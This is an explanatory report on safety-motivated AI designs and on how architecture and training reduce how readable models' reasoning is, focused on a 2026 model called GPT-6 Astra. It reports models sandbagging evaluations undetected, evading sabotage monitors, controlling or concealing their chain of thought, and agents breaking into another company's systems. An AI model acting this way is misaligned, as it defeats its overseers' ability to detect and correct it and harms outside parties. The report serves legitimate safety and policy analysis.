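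Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Its main result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, where possible Predictors are grouped by how closely they match the training target. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

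The theorem doesn't give a value for R or C. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and C to be small because no training signal rewards such coordination. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C in a large neural network. The researchers list requirements for rewriting the data but don't give a finished algorithm. Their guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. It also doesn't cover attempts to trick the Predictor with adversarial inputs, which a guardrail on a capable agent would have to withstand.

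Another difficulty is competitiveness. Consequence-invariance rules out rewarding the Predictor for bringing about preferred outcomes, which is how developers usually train agents. LawZero instead puts the agency in the surrounding code, but it hasn't shown that the combination can match an agent trained in the usual way.

LawZero planned to start from existing open-source models, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). It doesn't seem to have announced which ones it uses for Scientist AI. LawZero has published experiments on Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but these tested whether models detect interference with their activations, so they don't show which models Scientist AI uses.

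LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, said only "maybe" about a completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero has since secured Canadian and German government funding and, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, will set up its own computing infrastructure. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

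Even the guardrail could be expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying it must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. If so, someone has to pay for a second frontier-quality system, and checking every action could roughly double the cost of running an agent.

### Cognitive emulation and Safe Superintelligence

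The company Conjecture proposed another alternative in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It wanted "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). People should be able to say in advance what such a system can and cannot do, even if they haven't solved the problem of giving it the right goals. As the name implies, the system would reason in roughly human ways.

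Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* proposes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly, as components of larger workflows, rather than training one very capable model as a "brain" and attaching tools to it. Engineers could then test each component separately, though the components might still behave badly together. The approach still uses language models, so it mainly changes how much developers trust each one to do.

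Conjecture withheld most technical details of its design in 2023 because it was worried about other developers racing to build powerful and general systems. This has left outsiders with little to evaluate and made the design harder to adopt. No leading developer is known to have adopted it.

Even less is public about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product and that it would advance safety and capabilities together. The announcement didn't describe an architecture or training method. Because the company has no other products to sell, it may be able to tolerate an inefficient design for longer than its competitors, but this isn't evidence that it has chosen a more alignable one.

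### Whether to build on the dominant design

People who favour working within the dominant design argue that safety research has to apply to the systems companies will deploy. Anthropic has defended training frontier models partly by arguing that some safety problems appear only at that scale. SoLU illustrates why scale matters, since a benefit that seemed clear in smaller models had nearly disappeared at 50 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues concluded that researchers should test interpretability ideas on large frontier models.

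Small organizations have a further reason. When Conjecture announced its plan, a commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that a small player creates value through "transferrable or bolt-on components", such as the interpretability work Conjecture had been doing, and that a self-contained alternative would matter only if the company were extraordinarily successful. Another commenter defended the proposal on the grounds that nobody knew how to solve alignment, so any new approach that wasn't obviously bad was worth having. Both points are reasonable. A field with hundreds of groups has room for a few projects that will each probably fail.

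Opponents of the dominant design think added safeguards cannot fix its problems. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the dangers are "inherent to the methods used to train today's frontier AI systems". In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of its 2026 paper, Bengio complained that most AI is "trained to act like us, to imitate, to please". If he is right, a laboratory that builds better transformers for safety's sake is also improving the design that creates the danger and extending its lead over any safer one.

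LawZero's guardrail could have the same effect. According to a RAND Corporation report that Patriquin cites, investment in AI trust and security would encourage more companies to adopt AI. A product that makes commercial agents safe enough to insure would help their developers sell them. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, said his staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That attitude is sensible if the aim is to reduce harm, but it means LawZero could succeed without changing which paradigm prevails.

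The disagreement is largely about whether people can make the current kind of AI system safe enough. If they can, access to frontier models is extremely valuable, and an alternative that arrives years late is not. Otherwise, safeguards may only delay the danger, and someone needs to have a replacement ready.

The argument from influence also implies that a safety-focused lab at the frontier will sometimes use its position to change what it builds. Anthropic changed its training methods in this way when it developed constitutional AI. There is no comparable public example for architecture, and a company that keeps its designs secret can't expect competitors to copy a safer one.

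## OpenAI's recurrent-depth model and readable reasoning

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest recent test of whether safety concerns limit developers' choice of architecture. According to press reports, its design lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A year earlier, researchers from OpenAI and its main competitors had jointly asked developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such designs.

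### The 2025 request

Korbak and colleagues made the request in their position paper. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. All three later joined the public argument about Astra.

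The paper gives two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning. On hard tasks, it may need the text as working memory, since a transformer has no other way to return a late layer's result to an early one. On easier tasks, it may not need the text but still tend to write it. This tendency is less dependable than the need, because training could remove it, or a model could suppress it if it learned that someone was watching.

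Even if a model has to reason in text, people may not be able to understand that text. Korbak and colleagues expect that they can by default, because a network that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words in their usual senses. They use the term "externalized reasoning property" to mean that, on hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory and people can read it.

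Most of the threats they list come from training, such as heavier use of rewards for correct answers or rewards for reasoning that looks good. But a new architecture can also remove a model's need to write out its reasoning, even if nobody trains the model to conceal anything. One of their examples was the recurrent-depth transformer in a 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues.

The paper recommended that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. If people couldn't monitor an architecture's reasoning, the developer might consider whether to proceed and, if it released the model, explain the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

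The paper didn't ask anyone to rule out an architecture. It warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods, and it suggested that a dramatic gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. A company could therefore adopt some latent reasoning without breaking any promise in the paper.

OpenAI carried out much of the evaluation work. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests and examined how monitorability changed with pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) publicly released most of the test datasets.

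### How a looped transformer works

The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates recurrent depth with a four-layer transformer. Ordinarily, the numbers for a token pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 once. In the looped version, the output of layer 3 returns to layer 2, so that the middle two layers run three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model takes eight steps before the next token and produces no text between repetitions of the loop. In general, if a layers come before the loop, b layers are inside it and c come after, and the loop runs r times, the depth is a + r × b + c, which here is 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8.

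The network still has only four layers' worth of parameters, so it needs less memory than a network with eight separate layers. The outlet Understanding AI suggests that 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate ones. Astral Codex Ten expects a much smaller benefit, because a repeated layer applies the same knowledge again, whereas a new layer can store more. It cites an AI model's estimate that doubling the depth by looping was worth about 0.03 of a GPT generation, against about 0.25 for doubling the real layers. These figures are guesses, not measurements, and the true benefit probably depends heavily on the task.

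For an overseer, it makes little difference whether the extra depth comes from loops or from separate layers. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 dependent steps. A model with a depth of 100 has to produce text at least nine times along the way, while a model with a depth of 200 has to do so only four times, whether it has 200 layers or runs 100 layers twice. Either way, the greater depth gives an overseer fewer chances to notice the plan.

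A developer could easily extend looping, because another loop adds no parameters, whereas doubling the number of real layers roughly doubles the size of the model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made this point about Astra, saying that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence if it pushed the technique further.

Each extra loop uses more computation, however. With 8,000 layer-runs, the ordinary four-layer model can write 2,000 tokens and the looped one only 1,000. At some point a developer gets better answers from more tokens than from more loops per token. Astral Codex Ten also argues that nobody can yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem. Models learn step-by-step reasoning largely from human text, and no comparable collection of examples exists for reasoning in a network's internal numbers.

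### Opaque serial depth

In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed measuring this kind of hidden reasoning by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through something people can read. Redwood Research has since defined "readable" more strictly. The model must have learned its tokens by imitating material people understand, such as prose or code, and developers must not have repurposed those tokens to carry some other kind of data.

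Redwood counts depth in elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers into one. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is roughly

D ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, h is the length of the list of numbers for each token, n is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding up n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. Take a model with 100 layers, lists of 16,384 numbers (2^14) and a text of about a million tokens (2^20). Each layer contributes 56 + 20 + 17 = 93 operations, so the depth is 9,300.

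The depth stays at 9,300 however much the model writes, because every written token ends one hidden chain and starts another. If the same model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 18,600. A fully latent reasoner, which passes its internal numbers from one reasoning step to the next, multiplies the depth by the number of steps, so 1,000 steps give a depth of 9.3 million.

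Redwood says that no open-weight model with a written chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown little in open models over recent years, so even a doubling through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

A developer can calculate the measure from a model's design before spending anything on training, but it is only a proxy. Redwood considers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score a flaw in the definition, since the score comes from long chains of trivial calculations. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is also unusually deep for its number of layers, but in that case Redwood finds the cause, a change in architecture, somewhat concerning. The measure does not account for ordinary training, so reinforcement learning could make a model's text unreadable without changing its score.

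### The argument over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. According to that person, the technique improved performance but meant that Astra, and models like it, would reveal less of their thinking. The report added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that the greater worry was what would happen if developers took the technique further.

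*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes an immediate panic among safety researchers. Greenblatt thought the development might be the worst yet for AI safety if the report was accurate. He inferred from the report that Astra's recurrence was limited and that the model still depended on written reasoning, but he mainly feared that developers would go on to build models that reason almost entirely in their internal numbers. He was also concerned because he had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Kokotajlo first responded with a string of expletives. In *AI 2027*, the scenario for which his group is best known, a fictional company adopts latent reasoning in March 2027.

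Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on architecture. Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low and urged him to help establish an industry-wide standard, an idea that several OpenAI researchers also supported.

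In September, OpenAI confirmed a limit on Astra's depth and a decline in its monitorability. The claims about its use of recurrent depth, the effect on performance and the alarm inside the company came from unnamed sources. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions back to his post. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong essay that collects many of the reactions, treats limited recurrent depth as acknowledged by OpenAI, but the staff it quotes mention only "architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, who had by then moved to OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier laboratory trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at full scale would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that it hadn't arrived. He may have meant recurrence deep enough to replace written reasoning, so his post doesn't settle whether Astra loops its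 layers. Understanding AI later reported without qualification that OpenAI had introduced recurrent depth with Astra.

Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the worst possibility, a fully latent reasoner, which would be hundreds or thousands of times deeper than GPT-4. It is less informative about smaller moves toward latent reasoning. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If it was 120, as Astral Codex Ten guesses, Astra's depth could be as high as 240. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, would have shown how much OpenAI had changed in one generation.

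Several researchers became less worried after his reply. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too concerned about twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thought the risk of a slide towards many more loops was very serious. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagreed with the whole emphasis on readable chains of thought, arguing that they were always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and that coordinating everyone around them was a bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and has no replacement. Shavit's reply seems right, but Achiam's point still matters, because the sooner written reasoning is going to become useless anyway, the less performance a company should give up to protect it.

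### What the tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the model. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what the chain of thought contained, than Sol was.

Controllability is the share of cases in which a model obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while working it out. Overseers want a low score, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In a passage of the card that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, OpenAI gives these results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

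| Model | Share of chains of thought successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the same figures and says that the test included more than 13,000 tasks.

Six months earlier, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* had reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3 per cent of its chains of thought. That figure was for reasoning 10,000 characters long, and longer reasoning is harder to control, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's 60.9 per cent. In the accompanying study of more than 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A moderately high score was new for OpenAI, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already achieved one.

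Astra could also do much more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no chain of thought, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take a human about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that Astra's general ability would have suggested five to nine minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

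Another independent test, which Understanding AI cites, put Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought at 8.6 times those of the next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable succeeded on 20 per cent of tasks, Astra would succeed on about 68 per cent.

The results on catching misbehaviour were mixed. Astra could underperform on an evaluation undetected when OpenAI's testers instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside text about something else, and concluded that the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning did considerably better than those given only the reasoning. The UK institute could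 not complete its own tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Fewer flags can mean better behaviour or poorer detection, and *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the card's evidence for alignment relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, which the card itself describes as weakening. Tests that look only at what a model does are less open to this objection, but they may be unreliable if the model can tell that it is being tested.

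### How much the architecture contributed

In September, OpenAI's researchers attributed the decline mainly to the models' greater intelligence. Korbak said they believed neither architectural changes nor direct training on the chain of thought had caused it. Pachocki said models were thinking better without words, manipulating their own reasoning more skilfully, and increasingly mixing reasoning with conversation and tool use. Developers have to supervise much of that conversation, so some of the pressure from that supervision may carry over to the reasoning.

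*Astra is hard to monitor* says that capability explains a large part of the decline but probably not all of it, because the drop was much steeper than the earlier trend. In the March study, reinforcement learning had reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. But Korbak found that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, and that across several generations of models, controllability was strongly correlated with the ability to reason without writing. The training, the architecture or both had evidently changed.

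OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). As proxies for monitorability, the study used what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to Astra. Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed in the meantime, is a co-author of the study.

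The researchers found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did some architectural changes. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

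This gives architecture a larger role than Korbak's September statement did, though the study's summary doesn't name the changes or separate the effects of architecture, scale and reinforcement learning on Astra's decline. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Architecture now seems likely to have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it accounts for a tenth of the decline or half.

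The finding about perplexity matters in either case. Every leading developer tries to lower perplexity, because the purpose of pretraining is to predict text better. If lower perplexity alone lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, an agreement never to loop layers would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it.

Both proxies could exaggerate the danger. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers stressed that a model's ability to alter its reasoning doesn't prove that it intends to deceive, and in some of their tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

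The loss may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't trained against one. The method improved monitorability in all three of the deliberately degraded models they tried it on. Those models had become less monitorable through training rather than a change of architecture, so it is an open question whether the method would help with a deeper model that has less need to write out its reasoning.

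### Whether safety kept the depth down

If the reports about recurrent depth are accurate, safety concerns didn't stop OpenAI from adopting it, but they may have limited how much recurrence the company used. Pachocki has called preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of OpenAI's research. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which is otherwise very critical of OpenAI, accepts that the company kept recurrence low partly for this reason.

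A company with no interest in safety might also have stopped at a similar depth, because more loops mean fewer tokens for the same money and very deep recurrence is hard to train. Outsiders don't know whether a deeper version of Astra would have performed better, so they can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI gave up. Choosing not to use looping after it had become both practical and profitable would be a clearer sign of restraint.

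Cost already favors models that write out less of their reasoning. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 6,000 tokens uses 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP. A model three times its size that writes 1,000 tokens uses half as much. A company that answers millions of questions a day therefore has a strong incentive to choose the larger model.

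The position paper had a more visible effect on what OpenAI disclosed. The company began to report controllability in its system cards with GPT-5.4, well before the leak about Astra, and it published the bad results as well as the good ones. Pachocki's signature on the request probably helped. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice also makes such reporting a filing to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI disclosed much less about the design itself. The system card's section on data and training doesn't mention the architecture.

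OpenAI did say in the card that it would not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it gave no figure for the limit. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. That doesn't establish whether the newer model loops its layers, or loops them more, since better pretraining could have had the same effect. But monitorability fell again in at least some respects, and OpenAI judged the model fit to release.

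## Proposed agreements to limit hidden reasoning

OpenAI decided on its own how much hidden reasoning to allow in Astra. Each of its competitors has to make the same decision without knowing what the others are building. Safety researchers and some companies have therefore proposed agreements under which developers would jointly limit hidden reasoning, or at least disclose how much they allow.

### The monitorability tax

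The monitorability tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI has used the term for the extra inference compute that a smaller, more readable model needs to match a larger one that writes out little of its reasoning. In the earlier comparison between a 100-billion-parameter model and a 300-billion-parameter one, the smaller model used twice as much compute, a tax of 100 per cent.

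*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) weighs all the costs to a developer of keeping an architecture whose reasoning people can read against the benefit to society. It describes a coordination problem: everyone might gain if all developers kept such architectures, but each may abandon them for fear of losing to a rival whose models are cheaper.

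Suppose two laboratories each choose between a readable and a latent design, and each starts from a profit of $10 billion a year. A readable design costs its owner a tax of $1 billion. A laboratory that is alone in choosing the latent design takes $2 billion of business from the other. Each latent model in use also costs both laboratories an expected $2 billion, through accidents, lawsuits or emergency regulation. The annual profits, in billions of dollars, are:

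| | B stays readable | B goes latent |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A 9, B 9 | A 5, B 10 |
| A goes latent | A 10, B 5 | A 6, B 6 |

If B stays readable, A makes 10 by going latent and 9 by staying readable. If B goes latent, A makes 6 by going latent and 5 by staying readable. So A goes latent whatever it expects B to do. B is in the same position, so both go latent and make 6 each, when they could have made 9 each by staying readable.

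Let t be the tax, s the business that a latent laboratory takes from a readable rival, and h the expected harm to each laboratory from one latent model. A laboratory gains by defecting whenever t + s is greater than h. If t is less than 2h, both laboratories do better when both are readable than when both are latent. An agreement is useful to them when both conditions hold. If s were only $0.5 billion, neither laboratory would defect, so they wouldn't need an agreement. If the tax were $5 billion, joint restraint would leave them with $5 billion each instead of $6 billion, so they wouldn't want even a perfectly enforced agreement. A government still might want one, because the example leaves out harm to everyone else.

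Imperfect enforcement can still deter violations. A gains $1 billion by breaking the agreement while B keeps it. If inspectors catch one violation in four, a fine of more than $4 billion makes violations unprofitable on average. Quick detection can also deter A without a fine. If B notices within a year and switches to latent reasoning too, A gains $1 billion once and then loses $3 billion every year. Violations are hardest to deter when nobody notices them for several years, which is a realistic worry when companies keep their architectures secret.

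### Voluntary promises, laws and treaties

Delaney and colleagues propose different forms of coordination depending on the size of the tax. If it is small, companies could agree among themselves to keep chains of thought monitorable. If it is larger, a government could require this of all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models that fall below a standard. A national rule might drive research abroad or leave domestic companies behind, in which case governments would need an international agreement. That would be difficult, but possible if the United States and China both decided that readable reasoning was in their interest.

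They also recommend that, whatever the tax turns out to be, developers publish monitorability evaluations, governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case the present ones disappear.

Nobody can measure the full efficiency penalty for avoiding latent reasoning until a latent reasoner outperforms the best readable models. The team asked an informal sample of technical safety researchers how large it would be by the time AI reached human-level generality. Their median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning, though the answers varied enormously. In a separate commentary, one of the team's three members wrote that latent reasoning would probably win out if the penalty exceeded roughly threefold. If competitors quadruple their training compute every year, as in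 the earlier example, a threefold penalty puts a developer nine or ten months behind, and a tenfold penalty about 20 months.

The same author worried that an agreement could backfire. If it held for a few years and then collapsed, developers might rush to apply all their accumulated computing power to the newly permitted designs. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, the equivalent of 20 months of growth in compute could arrive almost at once. But a few more years of readable reasoning would let researchers study AI systems and use them for safety work while much of what the systems do is still visible. The author leaned towards preserving readable reasoning, but thought the case was less clear than when the project began, partly because ordinary training had already made some of OpenAI's models hard to decipher.

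The danger of a sudden jump seems greatest if the agreement breaks down. It would be smaller if developers agreed in advance on what evidence would release them from the agreement, and scaled up the new designs gradually once they had that evidence.

### Committing to an architecture

The simplest agreement is a promise not to train latent reasoners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposes a milder version in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The brief recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, at least until interpretability methods offer similar insight into a model's reasoning.

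The best argument for an architectural commitment is that it settles the choice of architecture before anyone has spent money on training. In an online debate among safety researchers in 2026, one participant pointed out that a dispute about a finished model is very hard to win. By then, staff have put months of work into the model and the company has strong reasons to release it. Going back to the old architecture means paying for the training run again, so the company will probably try some light additional training and call the problem fixed.

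Waiting for evidence that a new design increases hidden reasoning may also take too long. The design might add little to how well its first model can reason without writing, but make that ability grow faster with each generation. For example, the first models of the old and new designs might both be able to silently solve problems that take a person 10 minutes. If that time grows by half with each generation of the old design and doubles with each generation of the new one, the second-generation models would reach 15 and 20 minutes, a gap that could easily be noise. By the fourth generation, they would reach about 34 and 80 minutes, and the company would have built its software, hardware plans and expertise around the new design.

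An architectural rule is also relatively easy to write and check, because measuring opaque serial depth would identify a fully latent reasoner before training starts.

Smaller steps toward latent reasoning are harder to restrict. A ban on fully latent reasoning would allow the limited looping that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra. A numerical cap could cover it, but the number would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers would have a reason to build right up to it. Such rules also wouldn't stop better pretraining or reinforcement learning from making reasoning harder to monitor. They could even prohibit a latent design that people had learned to read better than text.

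*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have suggested a way around this last problem. Developers would keep transparent architectures, through their own commitments or possibly regulation, and anyone who wanted to depart from written reasoning would first have to show that the change didn't reduce monitorability. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer with the new design, but people would still have to agree on what counts as proof.

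### Committing to an outcome

The 2026 debate began with a different proposal, in which laboratories would agree to use a model internally only if testers, after trying hard, could not get it to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any technique the laboratory uses in practice, including interpretability. The proposer suggested starting with a joint statement or a transparency measure rather than a full ban.

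This commitment directly addresses the worry that models with latent reasoning could carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Developers' risk reports depend heavily on the claim that current models can't do this. If supporters of latent reasoning are right that interpretability can replace written reasoning, they can demonstrate it by passing the test. The commitment applies whatever caused the loss of monitorability, so unlike an architectural rule, it covers losses from ordinary scaling. A laboratory that fails the test can resume by improving its monitoring or undoing the change responsible, so the commitment doesn't permanently cap capability.

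The proposal's weak point is the testing. If testers train a model too hard to beat the monitor, they may create an ability it would never have developed in ordinary use. If they don't try hard enough, they may miss one it already has. The proposer called this probably the trickiest part and suggested matching the pressure the model would realistically meet in training. The critic who favoured an architectural rule replied that company staff would argue over how much pressure was realistic with every new model, and that the incentives would always favour release. Tests also cover only misbehaviour someone thought to test for, whereas people reading a chain of thought can notice problems they weren't looking for.

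The proposer answered that concrete evidence of harm makes it easier to get a design withdrawn. That is probably true of a design whose effects show up in a small prototype, but the answer is much less reassuring if the effects build up over several generations.

Passing a test also doesn't prove that the monitor is switched on. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover a company's everyday monitoring as well as the version it uses in evaluations.

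### Committing to disclosure

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) came out nine days after the first press report about Astra's design. Under the proposal, companies would regularly report three kinds of information but would not have to rule anything out.

The first is the approximate opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, meaning all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. These include internal research prototypes, because a design is easier to abandon early in its development. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but they might not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false claims to the evaluators.

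Companies could also state depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. If the open model had a depth of 9,300 and the company's deepest model had a depth of 18,600, the company would report a ratio of two. Readers would learn how much room there was for hidden reasoning without learning whether the depth came from loops or extra layers.

Companies would also share their evidence about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures could greatly increase latent reasoning, what evidence it would need to approve such a design, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood wants companies to reveal roughly how much research compute and how many researchers they devote to these designs,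 so that outsiders can object before a product depends on one.

Disclosure requires less of companies than either of the other commitments, and it addresses the fear in the payoff example that a rival has already defected. Davies and Bearman similarly argue that developers may hesitate to prioritize monitorability without some assurance that competitors are doing the same. Companies may also manipulate results less under disclosure than under a pass mark, since a bad result doesn't automatically block a model.

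That is its main weakness as well. OpenAI published Astra's decline in monitorability, attracted a great deal of criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough by itself. In their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they looked for five things:

- outside access to raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
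- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computed
- how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitors
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with actions alone

All three companies fully reported only the last of these, and they measured it in different ways, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

Opaque serial depth is also an incomplete measure of hidden reasoning. Redwood Research warns that AI agents could communicate in ways people can't read by passing parts of their internal memory to one another, with only a small increase in depth. It therefore wants companies to describe how their agents communicate. A binding cap on depth would need a similar requirement.

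Secrecy is another obstacle. Redwood accepts that its proposal would expose some intellectual property. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but also warned of a high risk of leaks. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have already fallen short of their promise to give evaluators the access an employee would have, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Redwood's proposed interviews with employees would reduce the need to share designs, but only if the employees were willing to contradict their employer.

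The critic in the 2026 debate suggested combining an architectural commitment with disclosure, which looks better than any of the commitments alone. A limit on depth would be set before training, when the architecture is least expensive to change, and regular reports would show whether reasoning was becoming less readable for some other reason. A company's release date also wouldn't depend on a disputed test score.

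### What companies have adopted

No leading developer appears to have publicly promised never to train a latent reasoner. The 2025 request by Korbak and colleagues did not bind their employers, and neither did the later support among OpenAI researchers for an industry-wide standard.

The Frontier Model Forum brief recommends norms and says that other considerations may override several of them. The recommendation applies only when all else is equal, so a developer can follow it and still adopt a latent design that performs better or costs less. If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI released a model with recurrent depth a little over seven months after the brief appeared. The brief may have given OpenAI's safety staff an argument for keeping the depth low, but it evidently didn't prevent the change.

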